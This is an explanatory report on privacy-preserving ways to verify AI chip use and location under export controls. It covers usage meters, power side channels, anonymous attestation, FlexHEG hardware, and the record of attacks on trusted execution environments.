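Inspectors would sample only some chips, but owners would have to keep transcripts of every training run, however small. A stored fragment of weights does not show whether it came from a large run or a small one, and owners could not predict which chips would be sampled. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell other work on chips, such as climate modelling, from training, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt.

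Shavit also treats the chips' owner and the model's developer as one party, which does not fit the company in Johor. The company's storage would fill up with pieces of its customers' models, which many customers would want to keep from it. Encrypting each copy with a key that only the customer holds might solve this, but then the company could not answer an inspector without the customer's help.

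Shavit left open how to make transcript checks both efficient and hard to fool. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed this as an unsolved problem.

### Certificates and meters

Baker and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation RAND, propose a certificate for every job instead of occasional snapshots. When loading a job, the operator would declare whether it was training or inference and where in memory the weights and data would be. The chip's system software would check this against the code and the movement of data, then sign a certificate. One certificate might record that a certain model came from certain code and data. To prevent operators from deleting certificates they would rather hide, the chip could keep a protected count of how many it had issued.

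The operator would hold the certificates and the records behind them. An inspector's tests would run inside a TEE or a jointly secured cluster, where a program would examine the model, data and code and give the inspector an answer as short as "pass" or "fail". This depends on trusted hardware working as promised, and such hardware has not always done so.

Short answers protect secrets only if the inspector can ask few questions. For example, an inspector might ask whether a customer's training data contains more than a certain number of documents, then change the number and ask again. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the exact count among a million possibilities. Inspectors may also want to keep their tests secret, because an operator who knew them could prepare a model to pass. The operator would then have to let an unseen program examine its customers' models. Baker and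 colleagues suggest that an agreed outer program could limit what the secret tests do, for instance by letting them run a model but not read its weights.

They limit the proposal to operations that use thousands of advanced chips for months, so the company in Johor probably wouldn't be covered. They also think the on-chip version has severe security problems and might require replacing chips already in use.

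Owners would give up much less privacy with a simple usage meter. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes signed counts of a chip's operations, memory transfers or traffic with other chips. Chips already keep such counts for debugging, but users can reset them. A secure meter would prevent resets and could keep its total when the power went off. The regulator would receive a signed figure without anyone inspecting a model or dataset.

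The same publication gives a less definite account of how to recognise the type of work. Counters might be enough, or the monitoring software might need to read the memory that the customer's program is using. Reading that memory would expose the customer's data to the monitor and give attackers another way in.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method in which the data centre keeps its own register of chip use and shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a forbidden run. If the company in Johor could account for 700,000 of June's 720,000 chip-hours, the other 20,000 would allow about 7 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. Inspectors could check the register by repeating some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. For the total to add up, however, the company would also have to declare its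 idle hours.

If a rule concerns only the amount of computing, the meter is clearly better for owners. The loss of confidentiality from snapshots and certificates is justified only if the rule concerns a model's training data or capabilities.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also recommends that chips share data only with the knowledge and consent of the owner or operator, and that designers publish the mechanism's code where they can. It suggests having chips enforce the rules themselves so that they send out less data. This would protect confidentiality, but the chips would block some of the owner's jobs.

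### Telemetry and Fleet Intelligence

Operators already collect a lot of telemetry to find failing chips and wasted electricity. Nvidia's chips report their load, memory use, power draw, temperature, clock speeds and data traffic. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that every Nvidia chip since the Pascal generation provides these readings, and that taking them once a second does not measurably slow the work. The readings contain no code, weights or training data, and operators can keep them inside the building.

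Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service sends telemetry outside the operator's own systems. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" that would monitor usage, configuration and errors. Operators can use it to track power spikes, memory bandwidth and the health of links between chips, and to find hotspots before they cause damage. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported in May that the service was generally available, free, for the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations.

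According to Nvidia's documentation, customers install the service's agent, a small monitoring program, on their own servers. The agent streams telemetry to a cloud service and can also attest to the chips' software. Nvidia promised to make the agent open-source, which would let an operator check what data it sends, but not what Nvidia does with that data afterwards.

Nvidia presents the service mainly as a tool for inventory, health and integrity. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reports that the Fleet Intelligence software measures the signal delay between a chip and Nvidia's servers, and is about as accurate as looking up the location of a network address. Such a lookup usually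 identifies the right country but often the wrong city.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that an optional tool may do little against smugglers. If Udinmwen's later report is correct, Nvidia's tool is no longer optional for cloud operators outside the United States.

### What power readings reveal

Telemetry can reveal what type of work a chip is doing, even though it contains none of the work's content. Rahman and Tajdari trained a program to recognise AI training from nine of the standard readings, taken once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) report in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that the program was 98.2% accurate, but that its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases of disguised training.

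Power draw alone can reveal what kind of work a chip is doing, if it is measured finely enough. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. The clearest sign of training came when the chip updated the model's weights. They tested only one chip, and somebody would have to install such a probe inside the data centre.

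Kimpson and colleagues studied whether one meter for a whole building is enough to detect training. Training alternates about once a second between heavy computation and a quieter phase in which the chips exchange results, and their method tracks this rhythm as it drifts. In simulated data centres, it detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, using five minutes of readings at a time and with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

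A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so an honest operator would set off about three false alarms a day if an inspector acted on each period separately. Kimpson and colleagues judged a whole day's readings together, which allowed them to use a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Their detector also responds to other loads with a similar rhythm, and they have not yet tested it on measurements from a real facility.

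In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* called it "likely difficult" to classify work by its power draw, but that assessment concerned a state determined to hide its training. Privacy concerns usually involve operators who are hiding nothing, and the newer results suggest that their work is fairly easy to classify.

Power readings can reveal more than whether a chip is training a model. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, cite earlier measurements in which a model's power use differed between reading a prompt and writing the answer. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that recovered the structure and weights of models, and even users' text, from side channels, the incidental traces of computing. These findings don't show that an ordinary power log exposes anyone's text, but a promise to collect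 "only electrical data" protects privacy less than it seems to.

How much power readings reveal depends heavily on their frequency. The building-level method needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a minute would hide the training rhythm but still show when the building was busy. A regulator who wanted to know only the amount of use could therefore ask for these longer averages and leave the more frequent readings with the operator.

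### The comparison with location checks

Supporters of location checks argue that existing telemetry makes the checks harmless. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund writes that the operating data that companies like Nvidia collect is "far more invasive than any location data" the Chip Security Act would require. It reasons that if collecting data on power patterns that could reveal training schedules is acceptable for the sake of profit, so is confirming that a chip remains within a 50-mile radius.

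The comparison is right about what the data contain. A few seconds of detailed power readings can show whether a chip is training a model, while a timed reply contains nothing about the chip's work. But much of the fund's evidence concerns operators who monitor their own chips with tools that Nvidia promotes. Those readings need not reach Nvidia or anyone else, but a location check always gives information to an outside party.

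Owners also have good reason to distinguish data they choose to share from data they must report. Operators who join Fleet Intelligence voluntarily get early warning of faults, and they can leave if Nvidia starts using the data to set prices. But an operator who must report a chip's location to keep an export licence can't opt out, and the report may trigger an investigation. Mandatory reports can therefore harm an owner more than voluntary ones, even when they contain less detail, because of what the recipient is entitled to do with them.

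However, not everyone has the same freedom to choose. A buyer with few other suppliers may feel unable to decline a service that Nvidia recommends, and the customers of the company in Johor choose neither the telemetry nor the location check. A coarse location check adds little for an operator who already streams detailed telemetry to Nvidia, but it would open a new connection for one who keeps all readings in-house.

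The fund's argument also creates a problem for its own side, because if telemetry is the more invasive of the two, owners should worry about any location requirement they can meet only by installing a telemetry service. A cloud operator that had to run Fleet Intelligence to prove where its chips were might also have to send Nvidia its load and power readings. Nvidia could then see that 1,500 chips had moved to a new site and that they had begun training a model there. A separate program that sent only its answers to timing challenges would avoid this.

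## Designs that prove a fact without revealing more

A program that answered only timing challenges would not require owners to send telemetry, but each answer would still identify the chip it came from. Cryptographers have developed methods that let a device prove one fact without revealing its identity or anything else about it, and Intel has built one into a very large number of processors. These methods are harder to use for export enforcement, because an investigator who learns that a chip is missing needs to know which one.

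### What minimal disclosure means

A check achieves minimal disclosure if the verifier learns only the answer to the agreed question. If the question is whether a chip is in Malaysia, the verifier should learn "yes" or "no", but not the city, the chip's identity or whether the same chip was also checked last week.

Ordinary encryption hides a message from outsiders in transit, but it does not limit what the verifier learns, because the verifier decrypts the message and reads all of it. An owner who sends BIS an encrypted list of 1,000 chip locations still discloses every location to BIS.

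The usual delay check also reveals more than the fact being proved, although Burga calls it fully privacy-preserving in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. Besides whether the chip is in Malaysia, for example, the landmark's operator learns which chip replied and when.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers have an exact test for whether a proof reveals more. They ask whether someone who knew only that the statement was true could have made up everything the verifier saw. If so, the verifier cannot have learned anything more from the exchange.

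Suppose, as a toy example, that a chip's secret is 6 and that everyone knows the numbers 2 and 18. Two to the sixth power is 64, which leaves 18 when divided by 23. The chip can prove that it knows the secret power without revealing it:

1. The chip picks a random number, 4, and sends 2⁴, which is 16.
2. The verifier sends back a random challenge, 2.
3. The chip multiplies its secret by the challenge and adds its random number, which gives 16. It divides by 11, because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, and sends the remainder, 5.
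4. The verifier works out 2⁵, which leaves 9 when divided by 23, and then 16 × 18², which also leaves 9. The two match, so the verifier accepts.

Someone who did not know the secret could produce the same record by choosing the 2 and the 5 first and working back to the 16, so the record reveals nothing about the secret. The live exchange is convincing because the chip had to send the 16 before it received the challenge. A cheat could guess a challenge this small, but real ones are far too large to guess.

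The owner also needs a limit on how many questions a verifier may ask about a chip's location, as with an inspector's questions about training data. Fifteen yes-or-no answers about ever smaller areas could narrow the chip's position from anywhere in Malaysia, which covers about 330,000 square kilometres, to an area of about 10 square kilometres.

### Anonymous attestation

The most widely used design of this kind began as Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA). Brickell, Camenisch and Chen created it for the Trusted Platform Module, a small security component in many computers, and an industry standards body adopted it. Chen's *Direct Anonymous Attestation* explains that users can choose whether a particular verifier may link their signatures. Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) extends the scheme with better ways to exclude a compromised device.

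An ordinary device key lets verifiers link all of a device's replies to one another. *Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2009) instead describes a group of devices that share one public key while each holds a different secret key. The maker creates the group and publishes its public key. As each device joins, it picks a secret number, and the maker certifies that number without seeing it. When a verifier sends a challenge, the device proves in zero knowledge that it holds a certified number. The verifier learns that a genuine member of the group replied, but not which one.

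It matters to owners that the maker never sees the secret, because a maker that kept copies could recognise every signature its devices ever made. This risk arises when the maker generates the secrets itself and installs them in the devices, which is convenient in a factory.

Each signature also contains two numbers that determine whether it can be linked to the device's other signatures. One is a base, and the other is a pseudonym, which is the base raised to the power of the device's secret. In the toy example, where the secret is 6, the base 2 gives the pseudonym 18, the base 3 gives 16 and the base 4 gives 2. If the device picks a random base each time, nobody can link its signatures. If the base comes from the verifier's name, the device gives that verifier the same pseudonym every time and gives every other verifier a different one.

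The maker can also use these numbers to exclude devices. If someone extracts a device's secret and publishes it, the maker adds it to a list. A verifier who receives the base 3 and the pseudonym 16 tries each secret on the list, finds that 3⁶ leaves 16, and rejects the reply. Anyone who has kept old replies can run the same test on them, so the device loses its anonymity in those too. Brickell and Li say in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation* that they intended this as a penalty. It seems harsh on a customer who rented the device honestly before somebody else broke into it.

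If the maker knows that a reply came from a compromised device but does not know the device's secret, it can list the reply itself. Every device must then prove, for each listed reply, that its own secret did not produce it. Brickell and Li accept the extra proofs because they expect that few devices will need to be excluded.

Intel disclosed in 2016 that it had shipped more than 2.4 billion EPID keys since 2008. This shows that a manufacturer can install anonymous credentials at far greater scale than AI chips would require, although it does not show how often anyone used them. The mathematics is easy to get wrong, though. Bernhard, Fuchsbauer and colleagues found in *Anonymous attestation with user-controlled linkability* that an insecure scheme could satisfy the formal definitions used to judge DAA schemes.

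### Why Intel moved to other schemes

Intel used EPID to attest to Software Guard Extensions (SGX), its trusted execution environment. Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018) said that the company chose EPID to protect users' privacy, but that large enterprises and service providers wanted to run attestation themselves. Intel then left EPID out of its newer server processors. It said the main reason was that its data-centre customers were moving to ECDSA, a common signature method without EPID's group anonymity, which gave them more control and made them less reliant on Intel's infrastructure. An Intel guide adds that some environments' requirements conflict with EPID's privacy properties. Intel shut down its EPID attestation service on 2 April 2025.

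These customers may still have cared about privacy. A company that checks its own servers has no reason to hide their identities from itself, and it wants to know which one failed. An owner who must answer to BIS or to Nvidia may have reason to hide them.

Still, the episode is a reason to doubt that the market will supply anonymous AI chips. Data-centre operators are the main buyers of AI chips, and when they had to choose, they preferred independence from the manufacturer to anonymity. A location check that used a unique key in each chip and ran on Nvidia's servers would give them neither.

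### Zero-knowledge proofs of location and computation

EPID hides which device is replying. In *Private Proofs of When and Where*, Girish, Gluch and colleagues (2026) aim to hide a device's location, except for the one fact the verifier needs. One of their examples is proving that a GPU, the type of processor used in most AI chips, is operating in a US data centre.

Their method starts from a timing test in which several trusted stations send signals that reach one place at the same moment. Only a device at that place can answer all of them in time. To hide its position, the device encrypts its answer and sends dummy messages timed as though it were at every other place on an agreed list, so the stations receive the same pattern of messages wherever it is. Before the test begins, the device commits to its encryption key so that it cannot later change how the messages decrypt by choosing a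 different one. It then proves in zero knowledge that the encrypted messages include a valid answer from somewhere in the permitted area.

An owner can produce the proof long after the test. If someone claimed that an owner's chips were in Shenzhen in March, and the chips had recorded their positions in this way, the owner could prove that they were in Malaysia that month without revealing where in Malaysia or anything about April. However, the chips would need to have taken part in the tests in March, before the accusation.

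This construction is theoretical and relies on the strong assumptions that every party knows its position and the time exactly, and that the stations follow the protocol even if they try to learn from what they receive. The second assumption is a problem for owners, who may want protection from a verifier that cheats. The work also grows with the number of places on the list. A grid of points 10 km apart would list about 3,300 places in Malaysia for every moment the test covered.

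Devices in several places can also work together to imitate one device somewhere else. Earlier research proved that no timing test using ordinary signals alone can rule this out. Girish and colleagues therefore rely mainly on tests that send quantum particles, and even these are secure only if the devices used to cheat share no more than a limited amount of quantum entanglement. Ordinary signals and equipment would be enough if a cheater could use only one device, but export enforcers could not safely assume that smugglers would use only one.

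Zero-knowledge proofs can also work for computations. In principle, a developer could prove that training a model took fewer than 10²⁴ operations without revealing the model or its training data. But producing the proof generally takes much more computing than the original calculation, which is a severe handicap when training already occupies hundreds of chips for a month. Letting trusted hardware do the checking is appealing in large part because it avoids this overhead.

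### A sealed unit beside the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, describes a design called FlexHEG. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that could read all the data and instructions passing in and out of the chip. The guarantee processor would check locally that the agreed rules were being followed and sign a short result, while the code and data it had examined stayed private.

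During a large training run, the guarantee processors would pass signed receipts to one another. Suppose three chips contribute 4, 5 and 6 × 10²² operations to a model. The receipts would total 1.5 × 10²³, and the last processor could then report only that the model took fewer than 10²⁴ operations. A regulator would learn neither the exact total nor the number of chips.

If anyone tried to open the enclosure, a circuit would erase the secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. The design keeps this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, which should matter to owners who fear a hidden kill switch.

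According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an enclosure that reveals tampering is enough for verification alone, because interference with large numbers of chips would be noticed. This would be safer for owners, because a false alarm would not destroy a chip that costs about $25,000, by Burga's figures for the H100.

Owners would keep much more control if FlexHEG units only reported and did not enforce. With a reporting unit, the owner can decide whether to answer a question, although a government may punish a refusal. An enforcing unit blocks forbidden work and might disable the chip unless the owner installs a firmware update about every three months. Petrie and colleagues conclude that verification-only units without mandatory updates are probably the best way to keep a chip from forcing its owner to reveal the chip's location.

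FlexHEG units do not exist yet, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes them as conceptual. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, while Petrie and colleagues think very high physical security could take several years. Any such unit will also be unable to enforce some rules. For example, if a customer uses a chip to search for flaws in software, the unit cannot detect whether the customer means to repair or exploit them.

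### Open designs and joint inspection

A guarantee processor would be well suited to spying on the chip's owner, since only its firmware limits what it reports. If the firmware were secret, the owner would have to trust the maker that the processor sent only "compliant". Petrie and colleagues therefore want the whole design to be open source. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* would keep the rest of the chip's design secret, since publishing it could help competitors copy the chip.

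Publishing a design does not prove that the factory followed it. Petrie and colleagues suggest dismantling a sample of components to see whether they match the published design. If 1% of a large batch had been altered, inspectors would need to examine about 300 units for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered unit. If each examination ruined a $25,000 chip, the sample would cost $7.5 million. Few owners could afford that alone, but a group of governments and large buyers could share the cost.

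Joint inspection would also give a foreign buyer more reason to trust the result if experts from the buyer's country chose some of the samples and watched the examination. A clean report from an American agency alone would do little to reassure a buyer who suspects that the agency asked for a backdoor.

Later updates are harder to control. The original FlexHEG plan would have made the hardware refuse any update that forced chips to report to an authority. Petrie and colleagues now think this is probably not feasible in early versions, because somebody would have to define "phoning home" precisely and write a permanent layer of firmware that enforced the definition without mistakes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that chips could reject updates unless several countries had approved them. That would stop one government from expanding the monitoring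 alone, but several governments could still agree to do it.

### A thousand chips licensed for Malaysia

Suppose BIS lets an exporter send 1,000 chips to the data-centre company in Johor, on condition that they stay in Malaysia with that company. Burga lists Malaysia among the places that modelling suggests may be diversion hotspots, and gives monthly checks as an example. Each month, BIS might ask for every chip's estimated position, a "yes" or "no" beside each chip's number, or just a count of the chips in Malaysia. The table assumes no other device can answer in a chip's place.

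| What happens | Position of every chip | Yes or no for each chip | Single count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten chips go to China and still reply | Shows which ten, and roughly where they are | Shows which ten | Falls to 990 |
| Ten chips go to China and fall silent | Shows which ten are missing | Shows which ten are missing | Falls to 990 |
| Ten chips go to China and ten others of the same model take their place | Shows which ten are missing | Shows which ten are missing | Stays at 1,000, unless it covers only the licensed chips |
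| Ten chips go to another company in Penang | Shows the move, if the check is precise enough | Shows nothing | Shows nothing |
| A Chinese-owned company rents the chips over the internet | Shows nothing | Shows nothing | Shows nothing |

BIS would lose little by giving up the positions. The yes-or-no list would still identify every licensed chip that left the country or stopped replying. It would miss moves inside Malaysia, which matter because a resale to a local shell company may be the first step in getting the chips to China. Position reports might give BIS a few weeks' warning, but the chips' owner would have to reveal every move of equipment between its own sites.

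If replies were completely unlinkable, the count would be unreliable because one chip could answer 1,000 times. EPID's pseudonyms could prevent this. If everyone used one base in June and another in July, each chip would have one pseudonym per month. The chip with the secret 6 might appear as 18 in June and as 16 in July. BIS could count the different pseudonyms in June but couldn't match them to July's.

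Someone could also substitute a chip from elsewhere for one of the 1,000. Brickell and Li describe an anonymous driving licence that reveals which group of licences it belongs to but not which one it is. If the 1,000 chips had their own group in the same way, a chip from outside it could not add to the count.

A count reveals less than a yes-or-no list, but it can lead to a more intrusive inspection of an honest company. At the 0.45% annual fault rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, four or five of the 1,000 chips would break down in a year. A count of 995 would look the same whether the other five were broken or in China. With a yes-or-no list, the company could show an inspector the five broken chips, but with only a count, the inspector might have to check all 1,000.

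None of these formats hides the company's network address, so some intermediary would have to collect the replies and pass them on.

### Anonymity against tracing

EPID's designers deliberately made it impossible for anyone, including the maker, to work out which device signed a reply unless that device's secret has leaked. Brickell and Li also saw no reason to exclude a device that had been stolen or sold, since it remains a "valid, authentic hardware device". That makes sense for a film service that wants to know whether a laptop will protect its films. But a smuggled AI chip is also genuine and working, and EPID conceals the only things wrong with it, which are where it is and who has it.

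Excluding a device because of a suspicious reply would not help much. If a chip answered from China, the maker could add the reply to a blocklist so that the chip would fail later checks, but nobody would learn which shipment the chip came from. A chip that never answered could not be excluded this way, because there would be no reply to list.

Work on FlexHEG faced the same conflict. In Dalrymple's original plan, chips would enforce the rules so reliably that no authority needed to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues dropped this goal, at least for early versions, because they doubted that anyone could justify so much trust in untested hardware. Inspectors would sometimes have to visit, and they would need a registry of owners and locations. Avellar and Grunewald accept identification from the start, since their location check uses a unique key in each chip.

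Full anonymity therefore rules out catching a particular smuggled chip. Owners can still ask for limits on who can link a chip's replies to its owner, and when.

### Identity only on failure, split custody and short retention

One compromise is to reveal a chip's identity only when it fails a check. Many group signature schemes already include a manager who can open a signature and see who made it. Brickell and Li rejected this design because the manager could open any signature at any time without the user's knowledge. Even if a rule allowed the manager to open only signatures from failed checks, the manager would still be able to open the others.

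Chips that don't reply are a problem here too, because a missing chip sends no signature to open. The verifier needs a list of the chips that should reply, though it could identify them by random numbers that mean nothing by themselves.

The number of honest owners who lost their anonymity would depend on the false alarm rate. If 2% of honest chips failed each month at random, about 215 of the 1,000 would fail at least once in a year. Under Burga's draft rule, checks would prioritize not missing chips in restricted regions, which tends to produce more false alarms. Requiring several failures in a row before anyone looked up a name would protect owners better, but it would slow the response to real smuggling.

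Splitting custody of the data makes it harder to look up names without good reason. The landmark operator could hold the results for chip number 7314, while a separate registrar held the record that the chip belongs to the company in Johor. BIS would receive the company's name only after the chip had failed its check. This would catch every case in the table that a yes-or-no list catches, and in an ordinary month BIS would learn nothing about honest owners except that all the chips had passed.

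The early Trusted Platform Module used a similar arrangement, in which an intermediary vouched for each device without telling the verifier which one it was. If the intermediary and the verifier pooled their records, or if the intermediary's records leaked, the verifier could identify the device. Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) removed the intermediary because of this risk and because the intermediary had to be available for every transaction. An export scheme cannot remove the intermediary, since investigators would trace a chip by pooling the records. Owners' privacy therefore depends on keeping the two record holders independent. If Nvidia both ran the landmark servers and kept the sales records, it would hold both sets of records needed to trace a chip.

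Keeping records only briefly limits the damage if this separation fails. The landmark operator could delete each passed check once the chip had passed the next one, and keep only the failures. Nobody could then reconstruct five years of a company's growth from the records. Investigators would lose some evidence of gradual movements, but they would still have the licence, which lists the original 1,000 chips.

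Owners have no direct way to confirm that someone else has deleted a record. The method of Girish and colleagues partly avoids this problem, because the stations hold only encrypted messages and the owner's side keeps the key. An owner could decrypt a single day's record to answer an accusation. But a court might order the owner to decrypt more records, and an owner who refused would probably look guilty.

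## How well trusted hardware has kept its promises

Splitting custody and deleting records protect owners from the people who hold those records. Most monitoring designs also rely on the chip to keep secrets and sign true statements, even when whoever has the chip would benefit if it failed to. Since 2018 researchers have broken the trusted hardware of Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The makers have fixed most of the weaknesses that an attacker could exploit through software. They disclaim responsibility for most of those that require physical access, which a chip's owner always has.

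### Two promises

As Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the maker of a trusted execution environment (TEE) promises that customers' secrets will stay inside it and that the signed reports remote verifiers receive are true.

At the data-centre company in Johor, the hospitals would rely on the chips to keep their patients' scans secret from the company, and BIS would rely on them for true reports. The reports are also unreliable if somebody can alter a program after the chip has reported on it, because they may no longer describe what is running.

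One weakness often breaks both promises, because the key that signs the reports is a secret inside the chip, and anyone who extracts it can sign false reports. Secrecy can also fail on its own. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which a malicious cloud host inferred sensitive data from protected programs. Intel said software inside the TEE can prevent this if programmers follow Intel's guidance, while AMD, in its own *TDXRay*, classed such techniques as known and out of scope. Customers therefore have to supply part of the protection themselves.

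An attestation report can be accurate and still mislead the customer who checks it. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a common way of connecting to a trusted execution environment (TEE). A customer could verify a genuine server and then unknowingly send data to a compromised one, because the protocol checks the server's software but not its location. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. An export check that relied on attestation alone would have the same weakness.

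### What the makers exclude

In October 2025 researchers defeated the newest protections of all three makers with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the company's position that such physical attacks are outside its threat model, the list of attacks that its product should withstand. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirmed that the researchers had exposed encrypted data, but said AMD planned no fix because physical attacks are also outside its threat model.

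Nvidia appears to promise more. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that the company's chips should withstand "basic physical attacks", including devices attached to memory connections, but not "sophisticated" ones. However, Nvidia's system also needs an Intel or AMD processor with its own TEE in the same server. Two months after this version of the white paper appeared, the October researchers used such a device against those processors, so Nvidia's promise can fail because of another company's product.

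The makers exclude physical attacks largely because protecting against them would make servers slower and more expensive. Goodin (2025) explains in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that Intel's first TEE protected at most 256 megabytes of memory, a small enough amount to encrypt strongly. Server versions often have to protect terabytes, and encrypting that much memory as strongly would slow the machine badly. Intel told Goodin that full protection would add significantly to the cost of owning a server.

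Buyers may not know about the exclusion. Goodin found that several large companies and more than a dozen other organisations described the protection in confusing, misleading or false terms. Nvidia had claimed that its system protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers".

The exclusion is easier to accept in cloud computing, where an outsider would have to get into a guarded building, but an export check has to work even when the suspect owns the building. Nvidia also excludes denial of service, so it doesn't promise that a chip will respond, and a smuggler can unplug one.

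Nvidia's threat model conflicts with some monitoring proposals too. In full confidential mode, Nvidia's chip turns off its performance counters because they could reveal what a customer is doing, and it gives remote managers only anonymous information about its health. A usage meter that relied on those counters would bring back the privacy risk that Nvidia turned them off to prevent.

### The record since 2015

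Intel released SGX, its first TEE, in 2015. In August 2018 researchers disclosed Foreshadow, a weakness that let attackers break both promises without physical access. Intel issued updates, and processors had to obtain new attestation keys. Researchers found more weaknesses in the following years, and in 2021 Intel dropped SGX from new consumer processors. In 2022 researchers reported that some machines with known weaknesses still passed attestation months after the disclosures, so verifiers who relied on the results would have trusted vulnerable machines.

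Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are newer TEEs that protect whole virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud customers rent. Intel plans to phase out SGX on servers as well, in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. The table lists the main disclosures of 2025 and 2026. "At risk" means that the maker described a possible failure without saying that anyone had demonstrated it.

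| Disclosed | Product | Secrets | True reports | Physical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | AMD SEV-SNP | At risk | At risk | Not needed |
| October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia Confidential Computing | Failed | Failed on Intel and Nvidia | Needed |
| January 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Failed | Failed | Not needed |
| April 2026 | Intel TDX | Weakened | Held | Not needed |
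| April 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Failed | Failed | Not needed |
| August 2026 | Intel TDX | At risk | At risk | Not needed |
| August 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | At risk | At risk | Needed |
| September 2026 | Intel TDX; SGX and AMD SEV-SNP also affected | Failed on TDX | Failed on TDX | Needed briefly |
| November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP (two weaknesses) | Failed in both | Failed in one | Not needed |

Even attacks that did not need physical access generally required privileged control of the server's software, which is hard for an outsider to get but not for the server's operator.

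AMD repaired the software weaknesses through updates. Google's researchers reported the February 2025 weakness, and AMD let customers confirm through attestation that a machine had the fix. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, from January 2026, rated another weakness low in severity and offered a similar update. It listed only a risk to integrity, although the researchers who reported the weakness had recovered a private key from a protected virtual machine and run code inside it.

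Makers' notices can therefore understate a problem. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rated the April weakness 5.9 out of 10 for severity and again mentioned only a risk to integrity, meaning that somebody might alter a customer's virtual machine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that the researchers could read the protected memory as well as change it, and forge attestation reports. A hospital that read only AMD's notice might have concluded that nobody could read its scans.

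Repairs can also take months to reach every machine. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that AMD's first fixes for the two November weaknesses were dated 12 August, but that AMD planned to give server makers the remaining firmware in November and December. Operators then have to get it from the server makers and install it.

Chipmakers' responses to physical attacks vary more. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls, in addition to protections such as TDX, reduce the risk to its chips. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) said that a physical attack fell outside the threat model but offered fixes anyway. The attack disclosed in September needed a device that cost under $200, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). It let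 the researchers read and change protected memory on an up-to-date TDX system and make an untrusted machine pass as a trusted one.

### When a key leaks

An update that fixes a weakness does not make a stolen key secret again. AMD's processors derive their signing key partly from the firmware version, so updating the firmware automatically gives the machine a new key. After the October 2025 disclosure, SecurityWeek reported that attackers could extract attestation keys and use them to compromise Nvidia's confidential computing. Neither Intel's notice nor AMD's mentioned replacing keys.

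The problem is worse for a device key that the manufacturer has fused into an AI chip. If the key leaks, the verifier can either keep trusting a key that somebody else may hold or exclude the chip from the scheme. Exclusion might leave an honest owner with a working $25,000 chip that can no longer meet the terms of its export licence. Any scheme that relies on fused keys should therefore give such owners another way to comply, such as an inspection.

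### Phones, clouds and audits

TEEs have also long been in everyday use. Most smartphones keep fingerprint data and payment credentials in a TEE or a separate security chip. Goodin describes TEEs as part of virtually every cloud service. The messaging service Signal uses SGX to protect the process that finds a user's contacts, and WhatsApp uses SEV-SNP to help protect its AI features. The makers' notices on the weaknesses in the table describe research findings, not thefts from customers.

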